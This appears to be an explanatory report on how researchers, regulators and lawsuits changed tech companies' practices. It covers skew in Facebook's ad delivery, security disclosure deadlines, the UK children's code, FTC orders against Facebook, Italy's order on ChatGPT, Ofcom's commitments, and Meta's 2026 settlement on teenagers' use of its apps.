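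Differences in who sees a job ad may simply reflect differences in the jobs people want or are qualified for. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by advertising pairs of similar jobs at companies whose existing staff differed by gender. Facebook showed an ad for delivery drivers at Domino's to relatively more men than a similar ad for Instacart, which had more female drivers. LinkedIn's delivery did not show this skew, so advertising jobs online does not inevitably produce it.

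Facebook made no known change to the delivery system in response to the 2019 study. It did replace one of the targeting tools covered by the settlement, which had let advertisers upload a list of customers and have Facebook find similar people. The new version ignored age and gender, but Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) that its audiences were skewed by age and gender nearly as much as before. Other information about users was enough to reproduce the pattern.

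The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the case the same day. Meta paid $115,054, which was then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for the company. The far more important terms required Meta to stop using its similar-audience tool for housing ads and build a system to reduce differences in who saw them. As an ad runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone the advertiser's settings made eligible, and adjusts delivery to bring the two groups closer. For example, if women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 65% of the actual audience, the difference is 15 percentage points.

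The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the difference be no more than 10 points for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An independent reviewer checked Meta's figures, and a court could enforce the terms until June 2026. At least while the settlement lasted, this change did better on the four questions about reach, measurement, duration and enforcement than anything Facebook had done voluntarily.

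But Meta could meet the targets without helping more people find homes. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by Imana, Shen and colleagues, tested the new system and found that it reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget showed an ad to fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it measured the balance of the audience rather than its size. The problem was avoidable, since another method the team tried reduced the differences without the extra cost.

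The legal remedy was narrow, like the improvements in facial analysis. The Justice Department's settlement covered housing ads, and Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but neither step covered education. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann reported in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) that Meta showed for-profit college ads to relatively more Black users than it did similar ads for public universities.

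Legal action still depended on outside evidence. ProPublica's tests gave the plaintiffs a basis for their case, and the academic work identified the delivery problem three years before the government's settlement addressed it. Facebook also found it hard to stop these researchers because they bought ads like any other customer. It could more easily stop the New York University researchers who collected ads through volunteers' browsers, and it disabled their accounts in 2021. But by 2018 Facebook had been caught breaking a public promise and had suffered little for it. Another embarrassing test was unlikely to make it change how it delivered ads, its main source of revenue.

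### Deadlines in security research

Security researchers can pressure companies by setting a deadline, which most auditors cannot do. They privately report a flaw to the software's maker and state when they will publish it, whether or not a fix is ready. The CERT Coordination Center, a US group that handles such reports, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own, allows 90 days.

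Thousands of flaws go through this process, so researchers can measure the effect of publication, which they could not do with only five facial-analysis companies. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. For each flaw, the researchers recorded when the vendor learned of it, when the public did, and when a fix, or patch, came out. Many flaws became public before a patch existed, so the researchers could estimate how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw was public, adjusting for the flaw's severity and the type of vendor.

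They found that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. As a hypothetical example, if a vendor had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would still be open after about 69 days. If publication raised that chance to 2.5%, half would still be open after about 27 days.

The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and differences in which flaws become public early can distort the comparison. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from the same research team and found that publicly disclosed flaws took longer to fix than privately reported ones. It suggested that researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that patches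 for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer.

That conclusion is doubtful. In the type of statistical model the blog used, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the blog's averaged coefficient for private disclosure was positive. Either the blog misdescribed the variable or its result supports the opposite conclusion. Arora and colleagues are more convincing because they tracked flaws before and after publication and got consistent results from a second data set. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is less certain.

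A disclosure deadline can speed up a patch before anything is published, because the vendor knows the flaw will become public if it waits. Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that vendors had fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported to them under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. The figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons, but most of them clearly could meet the deadline once they had one.

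Competition also seems to matter. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors patched a flaw faster when more companies' products shared it. This supports Buolamwini and Gebru's decision to name three companies together.

The method doesn't transfer easily to every harm. Once a security flaw is public, criminals can use it against the vendor's customers, who then demand a patch. This makes the threat of publication powerful, but it also puts innocent people at risk. Publishing evidence that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed created no comparable emergency for its advertisers. Researchers can also usually tell whether a security patch works by trying the same attack again, but nine months passed before ProPublica checked Facebook's claim to have fixed its housing ads.

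## Findings and orders by regulators

A regulator can fine a company that misses a deadline or even force its product out of a country, whereas a security researcher can only threaten to publish. Regulators change companies' conduct in three main ways. They can write a rule that binds a whole industry from a fixed date, even if nobody has accused a particular company of anything. They can investigate one company and order it to change after concluding that it broke the law. They can also close a case early by accepting the company's promise to change, called a commitment.

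### The children's code

The UK children's code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, sets 15 standards for any online service that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company built it for adults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data-protection regulator, wrote the code, and companies had to follow it from September 2021, after a year's grace period. They must make settings "high privacy" and switch off profiling by default unless they can show a compelling reason not to. A company that ignores the code risks being found to have broken data-protection law, which carries fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

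In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) tried to measure how companies had responded to the code and to two later laws. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans advertising to children based on profiling, and the UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to children. Wood is a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, so he isn't a neutral judge of the code, but anyone can check his list of changes, which he published with links.

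Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed for children since 2017 and which laws had led to the changes. Eight replied, giving limited information. He then searched press reports and the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announcements, and logged each change separately even when a company announced several at once.

He found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024. Of these, 63 were defaults or other built-in protections, 37 were tools that users or parents had to switch on, 21 gave people information, such as a simpler privacy notice, and seven improved ways to report problems or get help. Changes peaked at 42 in 2021. Of the 63 default changes, only 12 came before 2021 and 25 came that year, mostly in the summer and early autumn, around the code's deadline.

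Meta accounted for 61 of the changes, TikTok for 31, Google for 25 and Snap for 11. These totals don't show which company did the most for children, because the method favors companies that announce a lot, and Meta was the only one with a public timeline of its changes. Wood's team also heard privately about major changes that companies had never announced. An announcement also doesn't prove that a feature works, as later tests of Instagram's safety tools showed.

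Only five of the announcements Wood studied mentioned any law, and none mentioned the children's code. Facebook denied that any specific regulation had prompted its changes. But Google told the UK Parliament in September 2021 that it had added protections for children and teenagers to comply with the code. A year earlier, TikTok executive Theo Bertram had told a parliamentary committee that the code was "already changing our business operations". Companies have a reason to flatter lawmakers who may be about to write another law, but they also have a reason not to credit regulation, since that could encourage more of it.

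The pattern of changes across companies is better evidence of the code's effect than the companies' own statements. Meta, Google and TikTok all made more changes in 2021 than in any other year, although only Meta had its research on teenagers leaked. Many of the changes followed the code, such as making accounts private by default. The code very probably caused a good part of the 2021 peak.

Wood's method is less convincing for single changes. In January 2024, for example, Meta blocked strangers from messaging teenagers. Wood links this change to the new UK and EU laws, but Béjar's Senate testimony and the states' lawsuits were also recent.

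A separate count offers weaker evidence of cause and effect. Mootz and Blocker, in *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, listed 91 changes on six platforms between 2018 and 2023 and attributed them to the code. They included any change that brought a platform closer to the code's standards, so their method assumes the connection it is supposed to demonstrate. They also note that the companies they studied all belong to NetChoice, a trade group that sued to block California's version of the code. NetChoice objected on free-speech grounds, so the lawsuit doesn't prove that its members disliked the changes themselves, but it is in tension with their praise for the British code.

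### More changes, similar exposure

5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* summarizes Wood's second study, which covered 70 services, including games and AI chatbots, between 2024 and 2026 and recorded 108 changes. Only five companies answered Wood's questions this time, but several large companies said they lacked the resources to reply.

At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, optional tools, most often parental controls, had replaced defaults as the most common type of change. At the other services, defaults were still the most common. Few families use parental controls. Wood's first study cited a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had changed any settings.

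In *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, 5Rights, a children's charity that helped produce both studies, blames weak enforcement for the shift. That may be right, but part of the shift may simply reflect that companies had fewer changes left to make. A default change such as making teenagers' accounts private can be made only once, and the four largest companies had made many of the obvious ones by 2024.

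In *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026), Posos Devrani accepts that regulation changes companies' behavior but suspects that they are learning to satisfy regulators while the risks to children persist. Wood found that 46 of the 70 services used at least one method of checking or estimating age. But Posos Devrani's evidence includes a survey by the charity Internet Matters in which about a third of children said they had got around such checks, and more than a quarter of parents said they had let a child do so. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), 11 services still relied entirely on users to state their own age.

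Posos Devrani wants Parliament to repeal a section of the Online Safety Act under which a company that follows the official codes counts as having met its safety duties. Although companies can reasonably ask to know in advance what the law requires, the section also leaves them no legal reason to do more if the measures in a code don't work.

Surveys by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator that enforces the act, support her concern. The act's duties to protect children from harmful content took effect in July 2025. Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds surveyed in late 2025 recalled seeing or hearing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same as that spring. The share who recalled bullying content rose from 58% to 62%.

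The second survey took place only four or five months after the duties began, and both surveys relied on children's memories. The surveys also measured exposure to harmful content, so they can't show whether the children's code achieved its main aim of protecting children's data and privacy. But they undermine any claim that the many announced changes had quickly made children's feeds safer.

In July 2026, the UK government said that 16- and 17-year-olds would get default protections against infinite scroll and late-night social media use. If the largest companies are adding such defaults more slowly, this kind of rule could require them to continue.

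### Cambridge Analytica and the two FTC orders

The Cambridge Analytica case tested whether an order against a single company could be more effective. In 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, created a personality quiz app on Facebook that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz may have gathered information on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

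The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data Kogan had collected. Facebook removed the app and asked those involved to confirm that they had deleted the data, but it did not notify the users affected. The story attracted little attention until March 2018, when Trump was president and a former Cambridge Analytica employee, Christopher Wylie, told The Observer and The New York Times on the record how the firm had used the data. Facebook's share price fell sharply, and Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April.

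Within days of the 2018 stories, Facebook said it would cut off an app's access to a person's data if the person had not used the app for three months, and would give apps less information when someone logged in. In April it restricted the data that apps could take from groups, events and pages. By September 2019 it had suspended tens of thousands of apps as part of a review it had promised after the scandal.

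These were real limits, but Facebook had begun the most important fix earlier. It announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, and it applied the change to existing apps the following year, so Wylie's disclosure can't explain it. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had privately let dozens of developers keep this access longer, in some cases until 2018.

The FTC could punish Facebook heavily because the company was already under a consent order. In 2011 Facebook had settled charges that it told users they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. The resulting order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings. The order also required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years.

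The privacy assessments required by the FTC's 2012 order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period that included The Guardian's first story on Cambridge Analytica. The order was more useful afterward, because the FTC could seek large penalties if Facebook violated it.

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time, and accept a new 20-year order. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, and a false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties. The order also barred Facebook from targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied for account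 security.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, one of the dissenters, objected that it did not change the business model that had led to the violations, since Facebook could still collect as much data as it liked for targeting ads. He also criticized the broad release it gave the company and its executives from past claims. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have preferred to sue Facebook and Zuckerberg. The majority replied that a trial would have taken years and probably won less.

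The FTC's penalty equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and a court might not have imposed a larger one. But the order mostly regulated how Facebook made decisions, and Facebook could comply with much of it by documenting those decisions carefully. No published measurement shows whether users' data became safer. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had broken the new order too, and proposed banning it from making money from data on users under 18. Meta called this a political stunt.

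### Italy's order on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, got OpenAI to act within a month. On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on so much of it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

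In April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. By then it had explained more clearly what data it used for training and given Europeans a form to object to that use. People could also ask it to delete false statements about them. Returning Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

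That same week, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the setting came from months of work, not from the Italian order. She may have been right, since OpenAI could hardly have designed everything in four weeks. But the order set a deadline, and the form and the age question matched what the Garante had asked for.

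Most of these changes were modest. Users could lie about their age, and people had to find the objection form themselves. OpenAI did not have to retrain its models or give up the data it had already collected. The Garante succeeded partly because OpenAI could meet its demands quickly, and partly because OpenAI was losing Italian users every day until it did.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign about ChatGPT. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the period concerned, and said it would appeal. OpenAI had made its changes 20 months before the fine, so the fine could not have caused them.

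### TikTok Lite

The European Commission got TikTok to end TikTok Lite's reward scheme without fining the company or finding that it had broken the law. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in April 2024. Adult users could earn points by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, then exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform of TikTok's size must assess the risks of such a feature before releasing it, and the Commission said TikTok had not done so. The Commission was particularly worried about addiction among children, because it doubted that TikTok could keep them out of a scheme meant for adults.

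On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August the company promised to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another scheme that would get around the promise. The Commission made both commitments legally binding and closed the case, 105 days after opening it. If TikTok breaks them, the Commission can fine it without having to prove that the original scheme was illegal.

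TikTok's withdrawal of the rewards scheme was complete and enforceable, but it was also unusually easy. The scheme was only weeks old and ran in two EU countries, so TikTok lost little by ending it, and outsiders could easily check whether it was gone. The Commission never had to establish whether the rewards made anyone use TikTok compulsively, and the public has no better evidence on that question than it did before the case.

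### The commitments Ofcom obtained in 2026

Ofcom asked for changes to much larger and older products. On March 12, 2026, it wrote to the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and gave them seven weeks to respond. It wanted them to stop adult strangers contacting children, make children's feeds safer, assess the risks of new features before children could use them, and keep children under the minimum age off their platforms. Ofcom (2026) announced the results in May.

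| Company | Contact from strangers | Children's feeds | Children below the minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | Will adopt all the grooming protections Ofcom recommends, with age checks | Not a priority | Ofcom not convinced |
| Meta | Will hide teenagers' connection lists on Instagram by default and use AI to detect sexualized chats with adults | Will extend Instagram's teen content settings to Facebook | Ofcom not convinced |
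| Roblox | Will let parents switch off direct chat for under-16s | Not a priority | Not a priority |
| TikTok | Not a priority | No significant change | Ofcom not convinced |
| YouTube | Not a priority | No significant change | Not a priority |

"Not a priority" means Ofcom was less concerned about that company on that subject. All the companies except TikTok also agreed to tell Ofcom whenever they updated a risk assessment before a significant change, although the law did not require them to tell Ofcom. TikTok said it would do so where required.

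Snap's promise is the strongest evidence that Ofcom made a difference, because it applies only to children in the UK. If Snap had decided on its own that its product was unsafe, it would have had little reason to leave children elsewhere with weaker protection. Meta promised less than Snap and did not commit to the recommended limits on suggesting new connections to children or suggesting children's accounts to others.

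The companies conceded the least on feeds, as Facebook had after the 2021 leak. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe, and TikTok complained that Ofcom had ignored its existing protections. Ofcom disagreed, citing its survey, in which 53% of secondary-school-aged children who had seen harmful content recalled coming across it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube. These figures partly reflect how much time children spend on each service, so they don't establish which feed is riskiest.

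Ofcom noted that Snap, Meta and Roblox had not yet made the child safety changes they had promised. 5Rights was therefore premature in calling the commitments "definitive proof" that sustained pressure can drive companies to protect children (*Ofcom intervention pushes Snap, Meta and Roblox to commit to child safety*). Unlike TikTok's in 2024, these promises did not settle a formal case. If a company broke its promise, Ofcom would have to enforce the duties in the Online Safety Act.

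Ofcom (2026) announced on May 15 that X, formerly Twitter, had committed to reviewing reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content from UK users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X agreed to send Ofcom performance data every three months for a year. It also promised to block UK access to accounts reported for illegal terrorist content if it found that banned terrorist groups ran them.

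X met the review targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But in October Ofcom said it was still seriously concerned about how well X removed illegal hate content. The targets measure how quickly X reviews reports, not whether it makes the right decision, so X could meet them and still wrongly leave most of the reported posts up. The targets in Meta's housing-ad settlement had a similar weakness.

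Ofcom got a more tangible change from X through an investigation it had opened in January over sexualized images made with the company's chatbot, Grok. It found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems to prevent this before Ofcom reached a final decision. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, but X had not yet satisfied it about the illegal posts. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, cited X as an early example of changed behavior when he told members of Parliament that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

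### Fines that changed little

Some fines have led to no visible change in the product. In October 2018 the UK Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica. This was the most the law then allowed, and equal to about six minutes of the company's revenue that year. Facebook had announced its main restrictions on apps before the fine.

In 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing the data of children under 13. The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million UK children under 13 had used the app in 2020. TikTok appealed. The fine was for past conduct and did not require a new way of checking ages. Ofcom's survey in late 2025 found that 45% of children aged 8 to 12 were using TikTok.

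Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs it found online, refused to cooperate with the French authorities. France's data-protection authority told it in 2021 to stop collecting images of people in France, then fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply. Clearview had no office in the European Union and said that EU law did not apply to it.

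Ofcom has faced the same difficulty with small foreign websites. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that total. Many of the others had no UK assets for Ofcom to seize.

A site that hasn't paid its fine may still have changed its product, however. Oliver Griffiths, who leads Ofcom's online safety work, explained in the letter that Ofcom cannot ask a court to restrict a site just for not paying a fine if the site has since added age checks or blocked British users. He wants Parliament to change this. Ofcom's current power may therefore encourage a site to fix the breach but leave the fine unpaid.

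Pornography sites have responded more visibly than social media companies. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information, and the site introduced the checks. The ten most popular pornography sites in the UK also have them. Ofcom could state exactly what was missing and easily see whether a site had added it. A site that refused risked losing its British visitors. TikTok is far more exposed to British regulators than Clearview is to French ones, but the ICO's fine did not come with a comparable instruction.

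The size of a fine seems to matter less than what the company must do to end the case. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of tasks, and OpenAI had no Italian users until it finished them. Facebook paid $5 billion, hundreds of times what the Garante later fined OpenAI, but kept the business model that Chopra had objected to. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Garante asked for much less than Chopra wanted. A regulator that demanded a redesign of Facebook's advertising would probably have faced years of litigation, even if its instructions were clear.

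Companies have also fought requests for the data that would show whether their changes work. In February 2026 Ofcom ordered Meta, TikTok and X to hand over detailed figures on their moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the orders in the High Court and lost in October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). Such figures could let Ofcom check the companies' claims about their feeds while relying less on what children remember.

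## Lawsuits, and Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

In the United States, a lawsuit produced stricter limits on teenagers' social media use than Ofcom had obtained by asking. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to cap teenagers' daily time on Instagram and Facebook and to block most use at night, without admitting wrongdoing. The Wall Street Journal had published the leaked research on Instagram and teenagers almost five years earlier. The leak deserves some credit for the settlement, which also depended on many later events.

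### From the leak to the lawsuits

On November 18, 2021, two months after the Journal's story, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into whether Meta had broken consumer-protection law by promoting Instagram to young people. State laws let attorneys general demand documents and question witnesses before deciding whether to sue.

That took almost two years. On October 24, 2023, 33 states filed a joint suit in federal court, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*, and 29 of them were still plaintiffs when the case ended. Other states sued in their own courts. The joint complaint accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers of its apps and of illegally collecting data from children under 13. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by the state attorneys general and Meta, records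 that Meta disputed the claims and said it had acted reasonably and lawfully.

Some of the states' strongest evidence came from executives' emails, which Haugen had mostly not used. In 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Staff wanted to make the ban permanent, but Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in April 2020, according to the states' complaints. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful.

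New Mexico filed its own suit in December 2023, focusing on sexual exploitation. Its investigators had posed as children on decoy accounts and recorded the sexual messages and material they received. Meanwhile, many parents and school districts had begun suing Meta and its rivals, and their lawyers obtained further documents and testimony through discovery. In filings that became public in November 2025, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, described a policy of suspending accounts only after their 17th violation for prostitution and sexual solicitation. Meta said it had since begun immediately removing accounts involved in trafficking.

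### Getting past Section 230

Section 230 shields platforms from most claims over users' posts, so a suit blaming Meta for particular dieting videos, for example, would probably have failed early. The states and the private plaintiffs therefore focused on Meta's own conduct.

One claim was deception. If Meta told parents that Instagram was safe while its own research suggested otherwise, the claim concerned Meta's own statements rather than anything users had written.

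The other was defective design. In May 2021, four months before the Facebook Files, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. The parents of two young men killed in a high-speed crash argued that the filter had encouraged dangerous driving. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because the company could have made the filter safer without monitoring or changing anything that users posted.

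Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who handles the federal cases in Oakland, applied similar reasoning to individual features in a November 2023 ruling on the private suits. She let claims over parental controls and account deletion continue because a platform could improve both without changing what it published. She dismissed design claims over recommendation algorithms, endless feeds, and the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, because fixing any of them would affect which posts the platform showed and when. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned users about those features.

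This left the states with a fairly narrow case about design and a much broader one about deception. It also made them unlikely to win a trial by arguing that Instagram should have had a default time limit, though they eventually got one.

### Teen Accounts

Instagram launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, 11 months after the states sued. It automatically made teenagers' accounts private, allowed messages only from people they followed or were already connected to, and put them on its strictest setting for sensitive content. It also muted notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and reminded teenagers to leave after an hour a day, though they could ignore the reminder. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings, while those aged 16 and 17 could do it themselves.

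Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions, whereas very few users had turned on Take a Break, an optional tool. Some of these teenagers may have wanted to change their settings but been unwilling to ask a parent, so the 97% figure doesn't establish that they liked the restrictions.

The lawsuits probably contributed to Teen Accounts, but the public record doesn't show how much. State attorneys general and Meta told the court in August 2026 that they had been discussing a settlement for more than two years, so Meta was already negotiating with officials who wanted it to protect teenagers better when it launched Teen Accounts in September 2024. Congress was also applying pressure, since the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act that July. Meta presents Teen Accounts as the product of its work with parents and experts.

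### The verdicts and the trial in Oakland

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about the harm its apps caused. In Los Angeles, a jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for damaging her mental health. The second award was trivial for companies of that size, but thousands of other plaintiffs had similar claims pending.

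In the second phase of New Mexico's case, a judge decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Public nuisance law traditionally deals with harms to a whole community, such as pollution, and the judge likened Meta's platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). On August 6 the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change how its platforms work (KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*).

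The two New Mexico judgments came to $942 million. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, and at that rate it could earn that sum in about six days. Investors seemed unconcerned, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The order to change its products may have been more important, because other states could now ask for the same changes. No appeals court has yet ruled on the New Mexico judgments or the Los Angeles verdict, and Meta could still get them reduced or overturned.

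The trial in Oakland began on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, in a test case due to run through October. Arturo Béjar was the first witness, and told the jury that Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13. On August 25 the states questioned Francesco Fogu, a product design director at Instagram, about a 2023 slide deck he had co-written on responding to government regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that Fogu said he didn't remember writing it.

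Meta settled the next morning. Two years of negotiation had clearly produced most of the roughly 130-page settlement, so the slide may not explain the timing as neatly as it seems to.

### What Meta has to do

Fifty-two attorneys general, representing 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, joined the main settlement. Texas reached a separate agreement the same day with similar limits. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) sets out the main terms, which apply to users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook.

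| Subject | What Meta must do | Default or optional? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time | Limit use to two hours across both apps | Default, and only a parent can lift it |
| Night | Block viewing and posting from midnight to 6 a.m. | Default |
| School hours | Mute notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Default |
| Long sessions | Interrupt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes of daily use | Automatic |
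| Likes | Hide the number of likes and reactions on everyone's posts | Default |
| Feed | Offer a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalize | Optional, but parents can require it |
| Autoplay | Let teenagers stop videos from playing automatically | Optional, but parents can require it |
| Filters | Block cosmetic-surgery and extreme makeup filters | Practice ended |
| Age | Distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy | Applies to all accounts |

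Most of the terms last ten years. The time limits, which attracted the most attention, last five, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). A parent can remove the daily limit, so the Attorney General's description of the time limits as a "hard cap" overstates their strictness. The limits on time, night use and school-hours notifications also exempt direct messages, so a teenager can still be up at two in the morning messaging friends or hearing from a stranger who has got past Meta's other safeguards.

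Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta will also set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent (IAPP, *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*).

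The settlement requires much stronger changes than any that directly followed the leak. Most of the important ones are defaults, outsiders will check them, and a court can enforce them. Whether they reduce harm is still unknown. There is little public evidence so far even on whether Meta is complying, and the company has a year to bring its age checks up to the required accuracy.

### Who pays, and when

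The multistate and Texas settlements could together cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Texas accounts for more than $1 billion of that. Some reports give lower totals, such as $17.1 billion, because they count only the multistate agreement.

Meta must pay about $12.7 billion regardless of what other companies do. It can spread the payments over ten years, at an average of roughly 2% of its 2025 profit per year. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok, with half tied to each company's payment. For the states to collect all of it, both companies would have to introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each would have to match Meta's $5.3 billion, paying $10.6 billion between them.

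New Mexico's $942 million is roughly $440 per resident. The settlement is about $50 per resident of the states that joined, if Meta pays the full amount. Other states might have won far less than New Mexico, or lost, and appeals would have taken years. But the difference suggests why Meta might have preferred a settlement to dozens of trials.

Meta has also agreed to tighten the daily limit and lengthen the night block if its competitors accept equivalent rules, whether through a settlement, a verified voluntary commitment, or a new law. Meta's summary mentions only YouTube and TikTok, but the Minnesota Attorney General includes Snapchat among the apps that must adopt comparable terms. The condition could also fail if a new app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least half an hour a day on it for four months in a row.

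In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a far larger sum, $25 billion, in a separate case about its statements on data privacy, including those it made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). That case did not concern child safety, and the ruling came two months too late to influence the settlement.

### What Meta's staff had already proposed

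The settlement's best-known product change began as an experiment called Project Daisy. In 2019 Instagram started hiding like counts from some users, first in Canada and then in several other countries, including the United States. People could still see how many likes their own posts received, but their followers couldn't. These tests led to the 2021 setting that let users choose whether to hide like counts.

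Staff had also proposed versions of several other terms.

| Subject | What staff had proposed or considered | What Meta did at the time | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Hiding them (Project Daisy, from 2019) | Made it optional in May 2021 | Hidden by default for teenagers |
| Break reminders | Turning them on by default for teenagers | Rejected the idea, according to Volichenko, then adopted it in 2024 | Automatic prompts plus a two-hour limit |
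| Cosmetic-surgery filters | Keeping the 2019 ban permanently | Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in 2020, though Meta later blocked the filters for teenagers | Blocked for teenagers, along with extreme makeup filters |
| Private accounts | Making them the default, at an estimated cost of 1.5 million users | Waited until July 2021, and then included only new users under 16 | Meta must keep them private by default |

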